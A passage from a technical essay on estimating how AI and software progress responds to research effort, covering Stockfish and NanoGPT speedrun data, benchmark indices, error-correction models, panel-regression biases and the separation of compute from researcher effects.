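Log-linear regression can estimate λ and β separately. Taking logarithms of the growth equation gives:

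log g = log θ − β log A + λ log I

An ordinary regression of log growth on log technology and log effort estimates both parameters. It fails in any period without progress, because zero and negative growth have no logarithm. American productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues could not use the method for those years. Longer periods would be less likely to show no progress, but effort changes more within them, and the regression uses only its average.

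The regression can also separate λ from β only if technology and effort vary differently over time. If ρ is the correlation between their logarithms, n observations are only as informative for this purpose as about n × (1 − ρ²) independent ones. Fifty years of data are then equivalent to 9 or 10 independent observations if ρ is 0.9, and to about one if ρ is 0.99.

Maximum likelihood estimation adds chance to the growth equation and finds the parameter values that make the observed history most probable. Erdil and colleagues prefer it when data are plentiful, but the estimates of λ, β and r change substantially depending on whether the model treats researchers working at the same time as having independent luck or shared luck, as when a whole field is stuck on the same problem.

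Bayesian inference starts with a range of plausible values for each parameter and narrows it using the data. It is the only one of the four methods that can estimate λ and β from a single growth rate, but the estimates then depend heavily on the starting ranges.

### Stockfish and the leap of 2020

Stockfish has an unusually complete record. Its developers estimate how much each new version improves its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, and they know how much the rating rises when the program gets more computing time. Erdil and colleagues used the relation between computing time and rating to convert ratings into efficiency, with about 99 Elo points equal to a doubling. They measured effort by the number of tests run each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes. They had 255 observations of efficiency.

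Erdil and colleagues describe a steady upward drift, small fluctuations and a large jump in 2020, when the developers added a neural network to evaluate positions. The jump is a problem for a model that assumes random variation follows a bell curve. Suppose a program's efficiency usually grows by 4% a month, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and then grows by 60% in a single month. That is almost 19 standard deviations above the average, which a bell curve makps practically impossible. The model can then fit the jump only by greatly overestimating the volatility of every month, or by distorting λ and β so that effort seems to explain the jump.

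They therefore model random changes with a broader family of distributions, which includes the bell curve but also allows rare, large upward jumps. A single breakthrough then has less influence on the estimated effect of research effort. Even so, simulations of the fitted model seldom produce a leap as large as the one in 2020.

The fitted values are 0.39 for λ, 0.48 for β and 0.825 for r, with a standard error of 0.15 on r. Doubling the number of tests would speed up progress by 31% at first and eventually raise efficiency by 77%. The 95% interval for r is about 0.53 to 1.12, so the data don't show whether efficiency eventually grows faster or slower than effort.

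Effort helps explain Stockfish's progress. If it had no effect, adding it to the model would improve the fit this much only about 0.4% of the time. They also fitted the models with and without effort to the first 80% of the data and used them to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the model with effort. They chose the 80% cutoff to put the 2020 jump in the first part, because otherwise the comparison would have depended mostly on which model allowed for larger surprises.

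The direction of cause and effect is still uncertain. Volunteers may run more tests because the program is improving quickly. The usual solution is to find a variable that changes effort without otherwise affecting progress, such as an outage that shuts down the testing platform for a month. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable but did not find one.

Forecasters nevertheless rely heavily on these results. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives Stockfish more weight than the other fields because the Stockfish data are the best. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also draws heavily on the 2024 estimates. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes its λ of about 0.4 from Stockfish and multiplies it by 0.35 to allow for the cost of hiring more researchers. With the resulting value of 0.14, doubling spending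 on software research speeds up progress by only 10%. *GATE* describes the 0.4 as a return to human labour, but it was estimated from the number of automated tests, not the number of people. Testing a chess program is also far cheaper than testing a new method in a frontier training run.

### Software with sparse data

For the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress. They measured effort by counting the distinct authors who published on each subject. SAT solvers are programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan under limits such as a budget.

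| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Growth ratio | Bayesian estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

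The starting assumptions gave r a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5. A single growth rate narrowed this range a great deal, partly because Erdil and colleagues chose assumptions under which steady exponential growth was the typical outcome. Most of the estimates are therefore close to the growth ratio. For Stockfish, where better data were available, the growth ratio was nearly three times too high. The intervals in the table don't account for the risk of a similar error.

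The SAT estimate is the highest and has an especially weak basis. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time from Moore's law and a study that found algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Their figures imply that the number of SAT authors grew by only about 9% a year. If useful ideas came from a faster-growing neighbouring field, true research effort grew faster than 9% a year and r is lower than estimated.

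For language models, the estimate depends on how effort is measured. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) repeats the Bayesian analysis, using paper counts to measure effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the whole 90% interval is above 1. But Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power, which together grew by about 1.15 log points a year. Algorithmic efficiency grew by 1.1, so the growth ratio is 0.96.

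The estimate of r depends just as much on how progress is measured. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of the yearly gain in pretraining efficiency, including 3-fold, 2.5-fold at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. Dividing each growth rate by the same growth rate of effort gives an r of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.35, respectively.

### A record of hours worked

A more recent history comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR (2026) estimated that each 1% improvement since January 2025 has taken around 16 hours of work, and this figure stayed about the same as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. If λ is 1, a constant number of hours per percentage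 gain means β is close to 0, so ideas were not getting harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

The estimates of effort are rough. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records, which together improved training time by 9.8%. METR had a language model estimate the effort behind all the records from the code and discussions, then raised its estimates by 58% to match the contributors' totals. The two sources agreed poorly on individual records, and one contributor reported 40 hours on a change that the model judged to have taken about 7. With Stockfish's β of 0.48 and a λ of 1, the hours needed for each 1% improvement would have risen by 39% as speed doubled, an increase that could easily go undetected in data this rough.

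Estimates also depend on the starting date. METR puts the cost of a 1% improvement at about $200 for the earliest records and $2,500 for the later ones. Much of this rise may reflect a shift from borrowing techniques to inventing them. The early contributors mostly used techniques that others had already developed, and the history doesn't include that earlier work. METR found that an original change took about eight times as much effort per 1% as a borrowed one. An estimate based on the whole history could therefore overstate how quickly ideas became harder to find.

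### When effort does not improve the fit

In the simplest alternative to the growth equation, λ is 0 and progress does not depend on effort. A useful measure of effort should explain the history clearly better than this alternative does. Erdil and colleagues warn that in many cases no available measure does.

For the American economy, their main example, they estimated λ at 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. If research effort had no effect, an improvement in fit as large as the one they found would occur by chance about 13% of the time, too often to rule out a λ of 0. When they refitted the model to 100 simulated versions of the data, λ was negative in six of the refits, which would mean that more research slowed progress. Their estimate of r, 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, looks precise only because they first assumed that λ was positive.

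Research may still affect productivity. Technology and effort rose so closely together that the data could easily hide a real effect, and the measure of effort may be poor. Bloom and colleagues left out some technologies for that reason. For example, the price of light fell because of better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to count all the relevant research.

Stockfish passes the test, but the test can't be run on the four fields with sparse data because a single growth rate is not enough to compare the two models. The starting ranges for λ also allowed only positive values, so the estimates for these four fields assume that effort matters and show only how large the returns would be if it does.

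### One equation for five decades of AI

Douglas and Verstyuk call their benchmark index the Aggregate State of the Art in Machine Learning, or ASOTA. Their data come from Papers With Code, a public database of results. Only 1,106 of its 8,858 task-dataset pairs have ten or more results.

Douglas and Verstyuk update the index each day in three steps:

1. They calculate the percentage gain of each new record over the old one and average the gains, giving more weight to pairs with more results.
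2. They multiply this average by the number of new records and divide by the number of pairs that joined the database in the past year.
3. They raise the index by the resulting percentage.

Suppose one record rises from 80% to 84%, a relative gain of 5%, on a pair with 30 results. Another rises from 50% to 60%, a relative gain of 20%, on a pair with 10 results. The average gain, weighted by number of results, is 8.75%. If 400 pairs were added to the database in the past year, the index rises by 8.75% × 2/400, or 0.04%. If only 100 pairs had been added, the same two records would raise it four times as much. How fast the index rises therefore depends partly on how often researchers publish new benchmarks.

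The estimates also depend on how researchers report scores. A rise in accuracy from 98% to 99% counts as a 1% gain, but the same result reported as a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1% counts as a 50% gain.

Douglas and Verstyuk apply the same equation, with exponents of 0.2 for computing power and 0.8 for researchers, to this index and five other measures of output. They built the computing power series from American investment in computers, adjusted for falling prices and wear. They counted computer scientists and systems analysts as researchers. The 0.8 is the share of value added that went to pay in the American research services industry in 2017. They avoided estimating the exponents by regression because managers may hire more people or buy more machines when they expect research to go well.

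As a result, the equation has only one adjustable number for each measure of output, and changing that number moves the whole predicted line up or down. R² is the share of variation that the equation accounts for.

| Measure of output | Observations | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 25 | 0.93 |
| Papers | 26 | 0.88 |
| Chess ratings | 22 | 0.79 |
| ASOTA index | 14 | 0.73 |
| Language modelling benchmark | 9 | 0.71 |
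| Image classification benchmark | 12 | 0.66 |

R² is a lenient test for a series that rises steadily, so these values are less impressive than they look. If the logarithm of output follows a straight line, an equation that predicts only half of output's growth rate still has an R² of 0.75 under the usual definition.

Chess ratings and the ASOTA index both doubled about every 2.5 to 3 years, while papers and patents took about ten. The rise in AI's share of all computing plausibly explains some of the growth in recent benchmarks, but not all of it, because papers relied on the same growing input and did not speed up in the same way.

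Douglas and Verstyuk also point out that the outputs measure different things. Benchmark scores have a ceiling, chess ratings are relative to other programs, and more efficient software may raise benchmark scores more than it increases the number of papers published. The effect of software efficiency could explain part of the gap, but the ceiling can't, since it should make scores grow more slowly, not faster.

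For chess, the growth rate depends partly on the units used. Douglas and Verstyuk divide Elo ratings by 400 to get a logarithm. If this is a natural logarithm, like the ones they take of papers and patents, a 100-point gain counts as a 28% improvement. On the scale that Erdil and colleagues used for Stockfish, the same gain counts as a doubling.

### What a good fit shows

Two quantities that both grow steadily will be closely correlated even if neither affects the other. The table shows seven years of invented data for a benchmark index and the length of a city's bicycle lanes.

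| Year | Benchmark index | Yearly change | Bicycle lanes (km) | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 50 | – |
| 1 | 110 | 10 | 56 | 6 |
| 2 | 118 | 8 | 60 | 4 |
| 3 | 130 | 12 | 64 | 4 |
| 4 | 138 | 8 | 70 | 6 |
| 5 | 150 | 12 | 76 | 6 |
| 6 | 160 | 10 | 80 | 4 |

The levels of the two series have a correlation of 0.997, and a regression of the index on the lanes, with an R² of 0.99, would suggest that each extra kilometre raises the index by 2 points. But the yearly changes have a correlation of exactly zero, so the index rose no more, on average, in years of heavy construction than in other years. Economists call this a spurious regression. It can also happen without a steady trend if each year's value is the last year's value plus a random change, because both series then tend to wander far from where they started.

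Comparing yearly changes is a simple check, but it can miss effects that take several years to appear. Cointegration tests are designed for that case. They check whether two series that each drift over time keep a stable long-run relationship.

Douglas and Verstyuk partly avoid the problem by taking their exponents from separate data, so they could not adjust the slope to fit the trend. The match between the predicted and actual growth of papers is therefore evidence, but it compares little more than two growth rates, so any other input that grew at a similar rate would fit about as well.

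Steady growth can even hide an error in the form of the equation. Their equation relates the level of benchmark performance to the current level of inputs, so constant inputs would mean constant performance, whereas in the growth equation constant effort still produces progress. Both equations can nevertheless fit the same data when inputs and performance all grow exponentially.

A few dozen yearly observations also contain less information than the same number of independent ones, because each year resembles the one before. If 80% of any departure from trend carries over into the next year, 25 yearly observations estimate an average only about as precisely as three independent ones would. Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge that several decades of such data are a small sample, which is one reason they kept their equation simple.

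The problem is worse for estimating how long effort takes to affect performance. If the logarithm of effort grows by exactly 0.1 a year, its value five years earlier is always 0.5 lower. Replacing current effort with effort from five years earlier then changes only the constant in the regression, so an immediate response and a five-year delay fit the data equally well.

The two could be told apart using periods when growth wasn't steady, such as the "AI winters" of 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, when research stalled and funding fell. Douglas and Verstyuk note that these periods don't stand out in their data. However, their series have only one observation per decade before 2000, so the first winter falls almost entirely between two data points.

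## Delayed responses, partial reversals and the speed of adjustment

Analysts can use periods when research effort departs from its trend to learn how quickly performance responds, but they need an equation in which the response can change from year to year. The standard choice is an error-correction model, which has separate parameters for the immediate response, the eventual response, and the speed at which a field moves from one to the other.

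### From lags to error correction

Let y be the logarithm of the technology level and x the logarithm of research effort. In the simplest regression with lags, this year's technology depends on last year's technology and on effort in both years:

y = a × (last year's y) + b × x + d × (last year's x)

A full version also has a constant and a term for chance. Subtracting last year's y from both sides and regrouping gives:

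change in y = b × (change in x) + φ × (last year's y − κ × last year's x)

where φ = a − 1 and κ = (b + d) / (1 − a). The second equation only rearranges the first, so both fit any data equally well, but the second is easier to interpret.

The short-run elasticity is b, and the long-run elasticity is κ. The bracket is the gap between last year's technology and the level that last year's effort would eventually support. The speed of adjustment is φ, which is normally negative. At −0.6, the field closes 60% of the gap each year. (Growth papers that write φ for 1 − β use the letter for something else.)

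Suppose κ is 0.3 and φ is −0.6, and x rises permanently by one unit, which is a 2.7-fold increase in effort. The table shows how far y ends up above its old path for two values of b.

| Years after the rise | b = 0.5 (partial reversal) | b = 0.1 (delay) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Eventually | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When b is 0.5, y jumps to 0.50, which is 0.20 too high for the new level of effort. Over the next year, y loses 60% of that excess, or 0.12, and falls to 0.38. The technology level is 65% above its old path at first and 35% above it in the end. When b is 0.1, y starts 0.20 too low and rises by the same steps, which takes the technology level from 11% to 35% above its old path.

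A gain partly reverses when b is larger than κ. A negative coefficient on last year's effort, d, does not by itself show a reversal. In the reversal case d is −0.32, but if b were 0.25, d would be −0.07 and y would still rise from 0.25 to 0.28 and on to 0.30.

The gap that remains each year is 1 + φ times the previous one, so the time needed to close half of it is:

half-life = ln 0.5 / ln(1 + φ)

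The half-life is about nine months when φ is −0.6 and a little over four years when φ is −0.15, as in the earlier example of knowledge that wears out at 15% a year. The value of φ depends on the length of a period, since closing 60% of a gap in a year is the same as closing about 20% of what remains each quarter. Half-lives are therefore safer than values of φ to compare between studies.

If φ is −1, the whole gap closes in one period. If φ is below −1, the field overshoots. With φ at −1.4, for example, a technology level that is 0.20 too high is 0.08 too low a year later and 0.03 too high the year after that. The half-life formula then fails because it requires the logarithm of a negative number. If φ is below −2, the swings grow over time. Research fields are unlikely to swing like this from year to year, so an estimate below −1 more often reflects noisy data or a faulty method.

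### Whether a long-run relation exists

Estimating κ makes sense only if technology and effort are cointegrated, meaning that y − κx keeps returning to a fixed level even though each series drifts. Without cointegration, the two series have no long-run relationship to return to, so φ is zero, and a regression of one level on the other may be spurious.

In the most common test, an analyst regresses y on x to estimate κ, then checks whether the leftover gap tends to shrink after it has been unusually large. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) sets out this test for pairs of patent series on AI, AI-enhanced robots and traditional robots, country by country. It compares one kind of output with another, so it provides no evidence on how output responds to effort.

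Nothing ties a benchmark score to the number of people working on the benchmark in the way that trading ties a share index to the price of its futures. The index and futures prices can't drift far apart, because traders would profit from the difference. *Stock index futures trading impact on spot price volatility* (2021) reports an error-correction model for the CSI 300, a Chinese share index, in which the coefficient on last period's gap is negative and statistically significant.

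Short records make the test weak. Douglas and Verstyuk have 14 yearly observations of their benchmark index. If φ were −0.6, its standard error would be around 0.24, and the test statistic would be about −2.4. To reject the possibility that the series drift apart, the statistic must reach about −3.3, and somewhat further below zero in small samples. The test would therefore usually miss even a fast adjustment.

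An analyst who doubts that a long-run relation exists can model the yearly changes alone. In *Unit Roots and Cointegration* (Ericsson and Martinez, 2026), the economist David Hendry recalls a 1975 conference where he disputed this approach, which Clive Granger and Paul Newbold had recommended to avoid spurious regressions. Hendry objected that it threw away the information in the levels. Granger tried to prove him wrong, and the attempt led to the concept of cointegration. A regression on changes alone can still forecast short-run movements well, as *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes. But for the two cases in the table, it would show a large response in one and a small response in the other, without showing that both end at 0.30.

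The long-run relation can also shift. A well-known model of British consumer spending, which Hendry helped to build, assumed that spending stayed proportional to income. New economic policies in the late 1980s changed the relation, and spending fell by more than income between 1989 and 1991. The model forecast poorly because it kept predicting a return to the old ratio. The same could happen in AI. An error-correction model fitted to Stockfish's record before the leap of 2020 would have treated the leap as a gap from the old relation and predicted several years of slow progress while the gap closed.

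### What the growth equation predicts

The law of motion is itself a kind of error-correction equation. Taking logarithms and using r = λ / β gives:

ln g = ln θ − β × (ln A − r × ln I)

Technology grows slowly when it is high relative to research effort and quickly when it is low relative to effort. The returns to research, r, replace κ.

However, the share of the gap that closes each year isn't fixed, because it depends on how fast effort is growing. In the earlier worked example, this share corresponds to a φ of about −0.35 in yearly data. If effort stopped growing, φ would go to zero, since technology would keep rising slowly without settling at any level. A speed of adjustment estimated during a boom is therefore a poor guide to the speed afterward.

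The law of motion also rules out a partial reversal, since the lead over the old path keeps growing as long as the extra effort continues. If a study finds that b is larger than κ in a series for the technology level, the cause must be something outside the equation.

### Why an early gain might shrink

One possible cause is a limited supply of easy gains. Suppose ten easy improvements are available on a benchmark, and 100 researchers find two a year while 200 find four. After two and a half years, the larger group has found all ten and the smaller group has found five. After five years, the smaller group has also found all ten, and the larger group has lost its lead. The law of motion rules this out because it has no fixed pool of discoveries to exhaust. In a study of laboratories, copying produces a similar pattern, since a laboratory's lead shrinks when its rivals adopt its methods.

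In this case the early gain is genuine, so it should show up on new tests of the same skill and in measures of efficiency. The same improvements should also appear a few years later on similar benchmarks that had no hiring surge. The description of each record may also help, since an early burst made mostly of borrowed techniques, like the first records in the NanoGPT speedrun, would fit this explanation.

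On any one benchmark, a large response followed by a lull can occur by chance. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* describes a model in which improvements on a record tend to shrink, but about one in fifty is more than ten times as large as recent ones. If one of these large improvements happens to follow a hiring surge, it can look like a response to the hiring. Averaging across many benchmarks can smooth out large improvements that occur independently, but not those from a new method that raises dozens of scores at once.

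Another cause is tuning, in which researchers choose settings that happen to suit one set of questions. This raises the score without raising the technology level, and the benefit disappears when the test's owners replace the questions. If the questions are never replaced, the tuned record stands until a better but less tuned system passes it, and progress seems to stall in the meantime.

Researchers can check for tuning directly by writing new questions in the same way as the old ones and running old and new systems on both sets. If tuning explains the early gain, the scores of systems built during the surge will drop more than those of other systems on the new questions. Researchers who did this for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, found no evidence that repeated use of the original test had inflated scores. So tuning can't be assumed without checking in each case.

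Selective publication produces gains that are even less real. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) presents a model in which a team publishes only if its measured accuracy passes a threshold. Suppose a method's true accuracy is 80%, measured scores vary around it by chance with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and teams publish only scores above 80%. The average published score will be 81.6%. If a wave of new authors publishes small, noisy studies, published accuracy rises at once, then falls back when larger studies follow. Results from teams that committed to publish before they knew their scores would not show the early rise.

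### Errors in scores, effort and dates

Random error in scores makes adjustment look too fast. A lucky result this year creates a gap that disappears next year, even if real gaps last for a decade. Suppose a field closes 20% of its true gap each year, but half of the variance in the measured gap is noise that doesn't carry over. Gaps measured one year apart will have a correlation of 0.4, the same as if the field closed 60% of its gap each year and scores had no error.

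Correlations between measurements two years apart can help distinguish fast adjustment from slow adjustment hidden by noise. The correlation would be 0.16 if performance really adjusted by 60% a year, and 0.32 if adjustment were slow and hidden by noise. This difference could be hard to detect with only a few years of data. Running each system several times also helps by measuring the noise directly.

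Noise in scores produces a false reversal only if it rises with effort, which can happen when extra entries increase how much luck contributes to the record score. In that case, the average score of the top few systems should show a smaller early response than the record does.

Errors in measured effort have nearly the opposite effect. They weaken the estimated response, especially in the short run. For example, suppose log effort has a variance of 1 over the whole period, and its yearly change has a variance of only 0.1. An independent error with a variance of 0.05 in each year's figure adds 0.05 to the variance of the level but 0.1 to the variance of the change. A regression on levels would then understate the response by about 5%, and a regression on changes by half. Poor data on effort can therefore make an immediate response look delayed, but are unlikely to explain a reversal.

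Publication dates can create a reversal when analysts use them to date both effort and results. Suppose many teams finish work in 2024 but hold it back until 2025. The number of papers and the best published scores will both be low in 2024 and high in 2025, so a regression will show a strong short-run link between papers and progress, even though the research proceeded smoothly. The link will be weaker over longer periods because the shift in dates cancels out. Dating both series by when the work took place, or measuring effort by staff instead of papers, should remove the effect.

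Gringras and Salahshoor found a widening gap between published studies and the best models. If the delay and the pace of AI progress were both constant, the delay alone would produce a constant gap, so a fixed correction for it may not be enough. They mention publication delays, the cost of access to newer models and incomplete reporting as possible reasons, but don't estimate how much each contributed.

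### Short panels with fixed effects

A panel regression can also make adjustment look faster than it is. A regression with a fixed effect for each benchmark effectively compares each score with that benchmark's average over the sample. In a short sample, an unusually high score raises the average a lot, so later scores look low by comparison. The estimates then show scores tending to fall back after a good year. Economists call this Nickell bias, after Stephen Nickell, who derived its size in 1981.

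The table applies Nickell's formula to a simple case with many benchmarks and no effort variable. It gives the share of the gap that would appear to close each year in a regression.

| True share closed each year | 5 yearly changes | 10 yearly changes | 20 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 27% | 14% |
| 20% | 63% | 42% | 30% |
| 60% | 90% | 75% | 67% |

With five yearly changes per benchmark, scores appear to close half of their gap to trend every year even if they never return to any trend. Adding more benchmarks makes this estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the bias, which depends on the number of years.

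AI benchmark data consist of many short series. *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) uses 1,552 improvements in the state of the art on 435 benchmarks, with an average of fewer than four per benchmark and a maximum of 13. Filling in the years without a new record would lengthen the series, but only by repeating old scores.

Nickell bias can make a delayed response look like a partial reversal. The estimate of κ is the coefficient on last year's level of effort divided by −φ. Suppose the true values are 0.2 for b, 0.3 for κ and −0.2 for φ, so that the response builds over time. The coefficient on last year's effort is then 0.06. If ten years of data give an estimate of −0.42 for φ and the other coefficients are estimated correctly, the estimate of κ is 0.06 / 0.42, or 0.14. Because this is below b, the analyst would report a gain that partly reverses. In practice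 the coefficients on effort are also biased, so the error could be larger or smaller.

A simple check is to estimate φ separately in the early and late halves of the sample. A real speed of adjustment should stay roughly the same, whereas the bias nearly doubles when the number of years halves. Some estimators use older scores to correct for the bias, but they work poorly when scores change slowly. Simulating panels of the same length with a known φ is more reliable because it shows what the chosen method would estimate if there were no adjustment.

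### Fast adjustment and large responses

φ measures how quickly technology returns to its long-run path, and κ measures how far effort moves that path. Even a correct estimate of φ therefore gives no information about how much effort matters. If κ is zero and φ is −0.6, scores return to trend within a couple of years of any disturbance, and hiring more researchers has no lasting effect on scores.

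A benchmark that adjusts more slowly can still have the larger response from the first year. In an invented example with two benchmarks on which b is zero, the first closes 60% of its gap each year and has a κ of 0.05, while the second closes 10% and has a κ of 0.8. If effort doubles on both, technology on the first is 2% above its old path after one year and 3.5% above it after five. On the second, it is 6% above after one year and 26% above after five.

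The mistake is easy to make when the regression includes a time trend, because the gap is then the distance from a path that depends on both effort and time. A large and precisely estimated φ may only mean that scores stay close to the trend, which they would also do if effort had no effect. Any conclusion about research effort drawn from φ therefore depends on κ and its uncertainty.

### Estimated lags in AI and in patents

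There is no established estimate of the lag or the speed of adjustment for AI benchmarks. The results that later writers quote from Besiroglu's 2020 thesis concern the fall in research productivity, not how long effort takes to have an effect. Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) and Douglas and Verstyuk both assume that performance responds immediately.

Fitted growth equations imply a speed of adjustment. For example, the Stockfish estimates of Erdil and colleagues imply a half-life of about eight years. But this figure depends on the assumed law of motion, so it isn't an independent measurement of the delay. An equation that allowed for a reversal might fit the same data.

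Economists have measured lags more directly by comparing research spending with patents. The classic study, by Hall, Griliches and Hausman (1986), looked at American manufacturing firms in the 1970s and found a strong effect of research spending on patents within the same year and little sign of a long lag. The evidence against a long lag is weak, though, because a firm's research budget changes so gradually that the effect of this year's spending is hard to separate from the effect of last year's. Firms may also patent an invention early in a project and do much of the spending afterwards, when they turn it into a product.

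Later work found more delay. In *The lag structure of the relationship between patenting and internal R&D revisited*, Wang and Hagedoorn (2014) studied pharmaceutical companies worldwide from 1986 to 2000 and report direct evidence that research spending has lagged effects on patenting. They used two models, one that includes past research spending directly and one in which past patents carry its effect forward. The longer lag is unsurprising because drug research is slow.

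*The International Dynamics of R&D and Innovation* (Bottazzi and Peri, 2005) is the closest parallel to the error-correction model above. It covers 15 rich countries from 1973 to 1999, measuring research effort by the number of people employed in research and development, and new ideas by the number of inventions for which a country's residents filed international patent applications. It finds that a country's research employment, its accumulated stock of ideas and the stock in the rest of the world move together in the long run. In an error-correction model built on that relation, an increase in American research had its largest effect on innovation, both in the United States and abroad, after five to ten years.

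This is compatible with the immediate effect that Hall, Griliches and Hausman found. Bottazzi and Peri also assume that research produces ideas within the same year, citing the 1986 study. The longer delay comes from later researchers building on those ideas. The effect may fade after ten years only because the original increase in research has faded, so the peak isn't necessarily a sign of partial reversal.

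According to FORRT's *The International Dynamics of R&D and Innovation*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, Bottasso and colleagues (2014) reproduced the baseline estimates and then allowed for shocks that hit several countries at once. The main results held, and ideas from abroad mattered even more than in the original study.

A delay of five to ten years for whole countries doesn't apply directly to AI, where experiments are shorter and effort has grown much faster, but the two-stage pattern may well apply. If it does, a regression that links each benchmark to its own researchers would capture the quick effect of their work and miss the slower effect on everyone who builds on it.

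## Separating research effort from computing power and time trends

Even with the right lags, a regression can overstate the effect of research effort, because the number of AI researchers, the computing power they use and the scores of their systems have all grown together for more than a decade. To isolate the effect of research effort, an analyst has to remove the part of the rise in scores that came from computing power and the part that would have happened anyway.

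### Two routes from compute to scores

Compute raises scores directly when a developer uses it with existing methods to train a larger model or train on more data. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the underlying pattern, in which a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls along a power law as model size, data and compute grow. Compute also raises scores through research, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments.

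The two effects differ in timing. Cunningham and colleagues put the direct effect at about 6.5 ECI points per natural-log unit of training compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. For the effect through research, suppose experimental compute makes up 67% of research costs, λ and β are both 0.5, and algorithmic efficiency has been growing threefold a year. Doubling experimental compute then raises research effort by 59%. The table shows the resulting gains over the old path in ECI points, ignoring the months it takes to train a model.

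| Years after the doubling | Twice the training compute | Twice the experimental compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Eventually | 4.5 | 3.0 |

If a laboratory doubles both, its score rises by 4.5 points immediately and eventually by 7.5. If the laboratory also hired people that year, an analyst who counts only staff would attribute the entire gain to the new hires.

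The two routes are hard to separate in practice because larger training runs often fail without new research. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, argue that research on model design since 2019 has contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable or runs out of memory, and much of the research addressed these problems. A regression that holds training compute fixed misses this contribution because it attributes the whole gain from a larger run to compute.

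### What happens when a regression leaves compute out

Suppose that each doubling of researchers adds 4 points to a capability index and each doubling of compute adds 3. The number of researchers doubles every year and compute doubles every six months, so the index rises by 4 + 3 × 2 = 10 points a year. An analyst without data on compute regresses the index on the number of researchers and finds that each doubling adds 10 points, two and a half times the true effect. In general:

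estimated effect = true effect + effect of compute × (doublings of compute per doubling of researchers)

Economists call this omitted-variable bias. More years of data don't reduce it.

Adding a time trend is the obvious remedy. If compute grows steadily, the trend picks up its 6 points a year and leaves researchers with their own 4. But the number of researchers also grows steadily, so the trend absorbs most of its movement too. Suppose that number strays from steady growth by about a tenth of a doubling in a typical year, and the index has a random error of 1 point. Ten years of data would then give roughly these results:

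| Variables in the regression | Average estimate per doubling of researchers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 10 | 0.1 |
| Researchers and a time trend | 4 | 3 |

The estimate is precise but wrong if the regression omits the time trend. Including the trend makes it right on average, but so imprecise that it could easily come out at 0 or at 8. Someone who gets a result near zero might conclude that research effort doesn't matter, even though including the trend leaves almost no evidence about its effect. If the number of researchers grew at a perfectly steady rate, the regression could not separate its effect from that of time at all.

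Controlling for a time trend leaves only brief surges and dips in research effort, so the coefficient mostly reflects the short-run response. If the gain from new researchers builds over several years, the estimate will be too low even with perfect data.

Controlling for compute is better where figures exist, especially if several laboratories expanded at different rates. But spending on training data has grown as well, so without a time trend or a measure of data, the estimated effect of researchers would still include some of the effect of that spending.

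### How to separate efficiency from training compute

Studies of algorithmic efficiency make deliberate use of a time trend. They control for training compute and treat the improvement that remains over time as better methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a standard scaling law and let efficiency grow at a constant rate. In simplified notation, their equation is:

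loss = a / (N × e^(nt))^p + b / (D × e^(dt))^q

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), D is the amount of training data, and t is the time in years. The constants p and q describe how quickly loss falls as model size and data increase. Better methods make a model perform as if it had more parameters and more data, and n and d are the yearly rates at which these effective gains grow. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a fixed loss falls at a yearly rate of n + d. If n is 0.5 and d is 0.6, a developer can match last year's loss with 39% fewer parameters and 45% less data, and so a third of the compute.

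Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to about 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, using losses on three standard collections of text. After trying around 90 versions, they found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which means efficiency rose nearly threefold a year. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this trend gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while the compute that developers used grew about a million-fold. Measured in logarithms, compute accounts for 58% of the combined growth. They never observed a 22,000-fold gain in their data, so the comparison relies on the trend holding over the whole period.

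The equation contains no measure of research effort. It uses time as a proxy for everything researchers did, so the result can supply the growth rate in the law of motion but can't show how that rate responds to more researchers.

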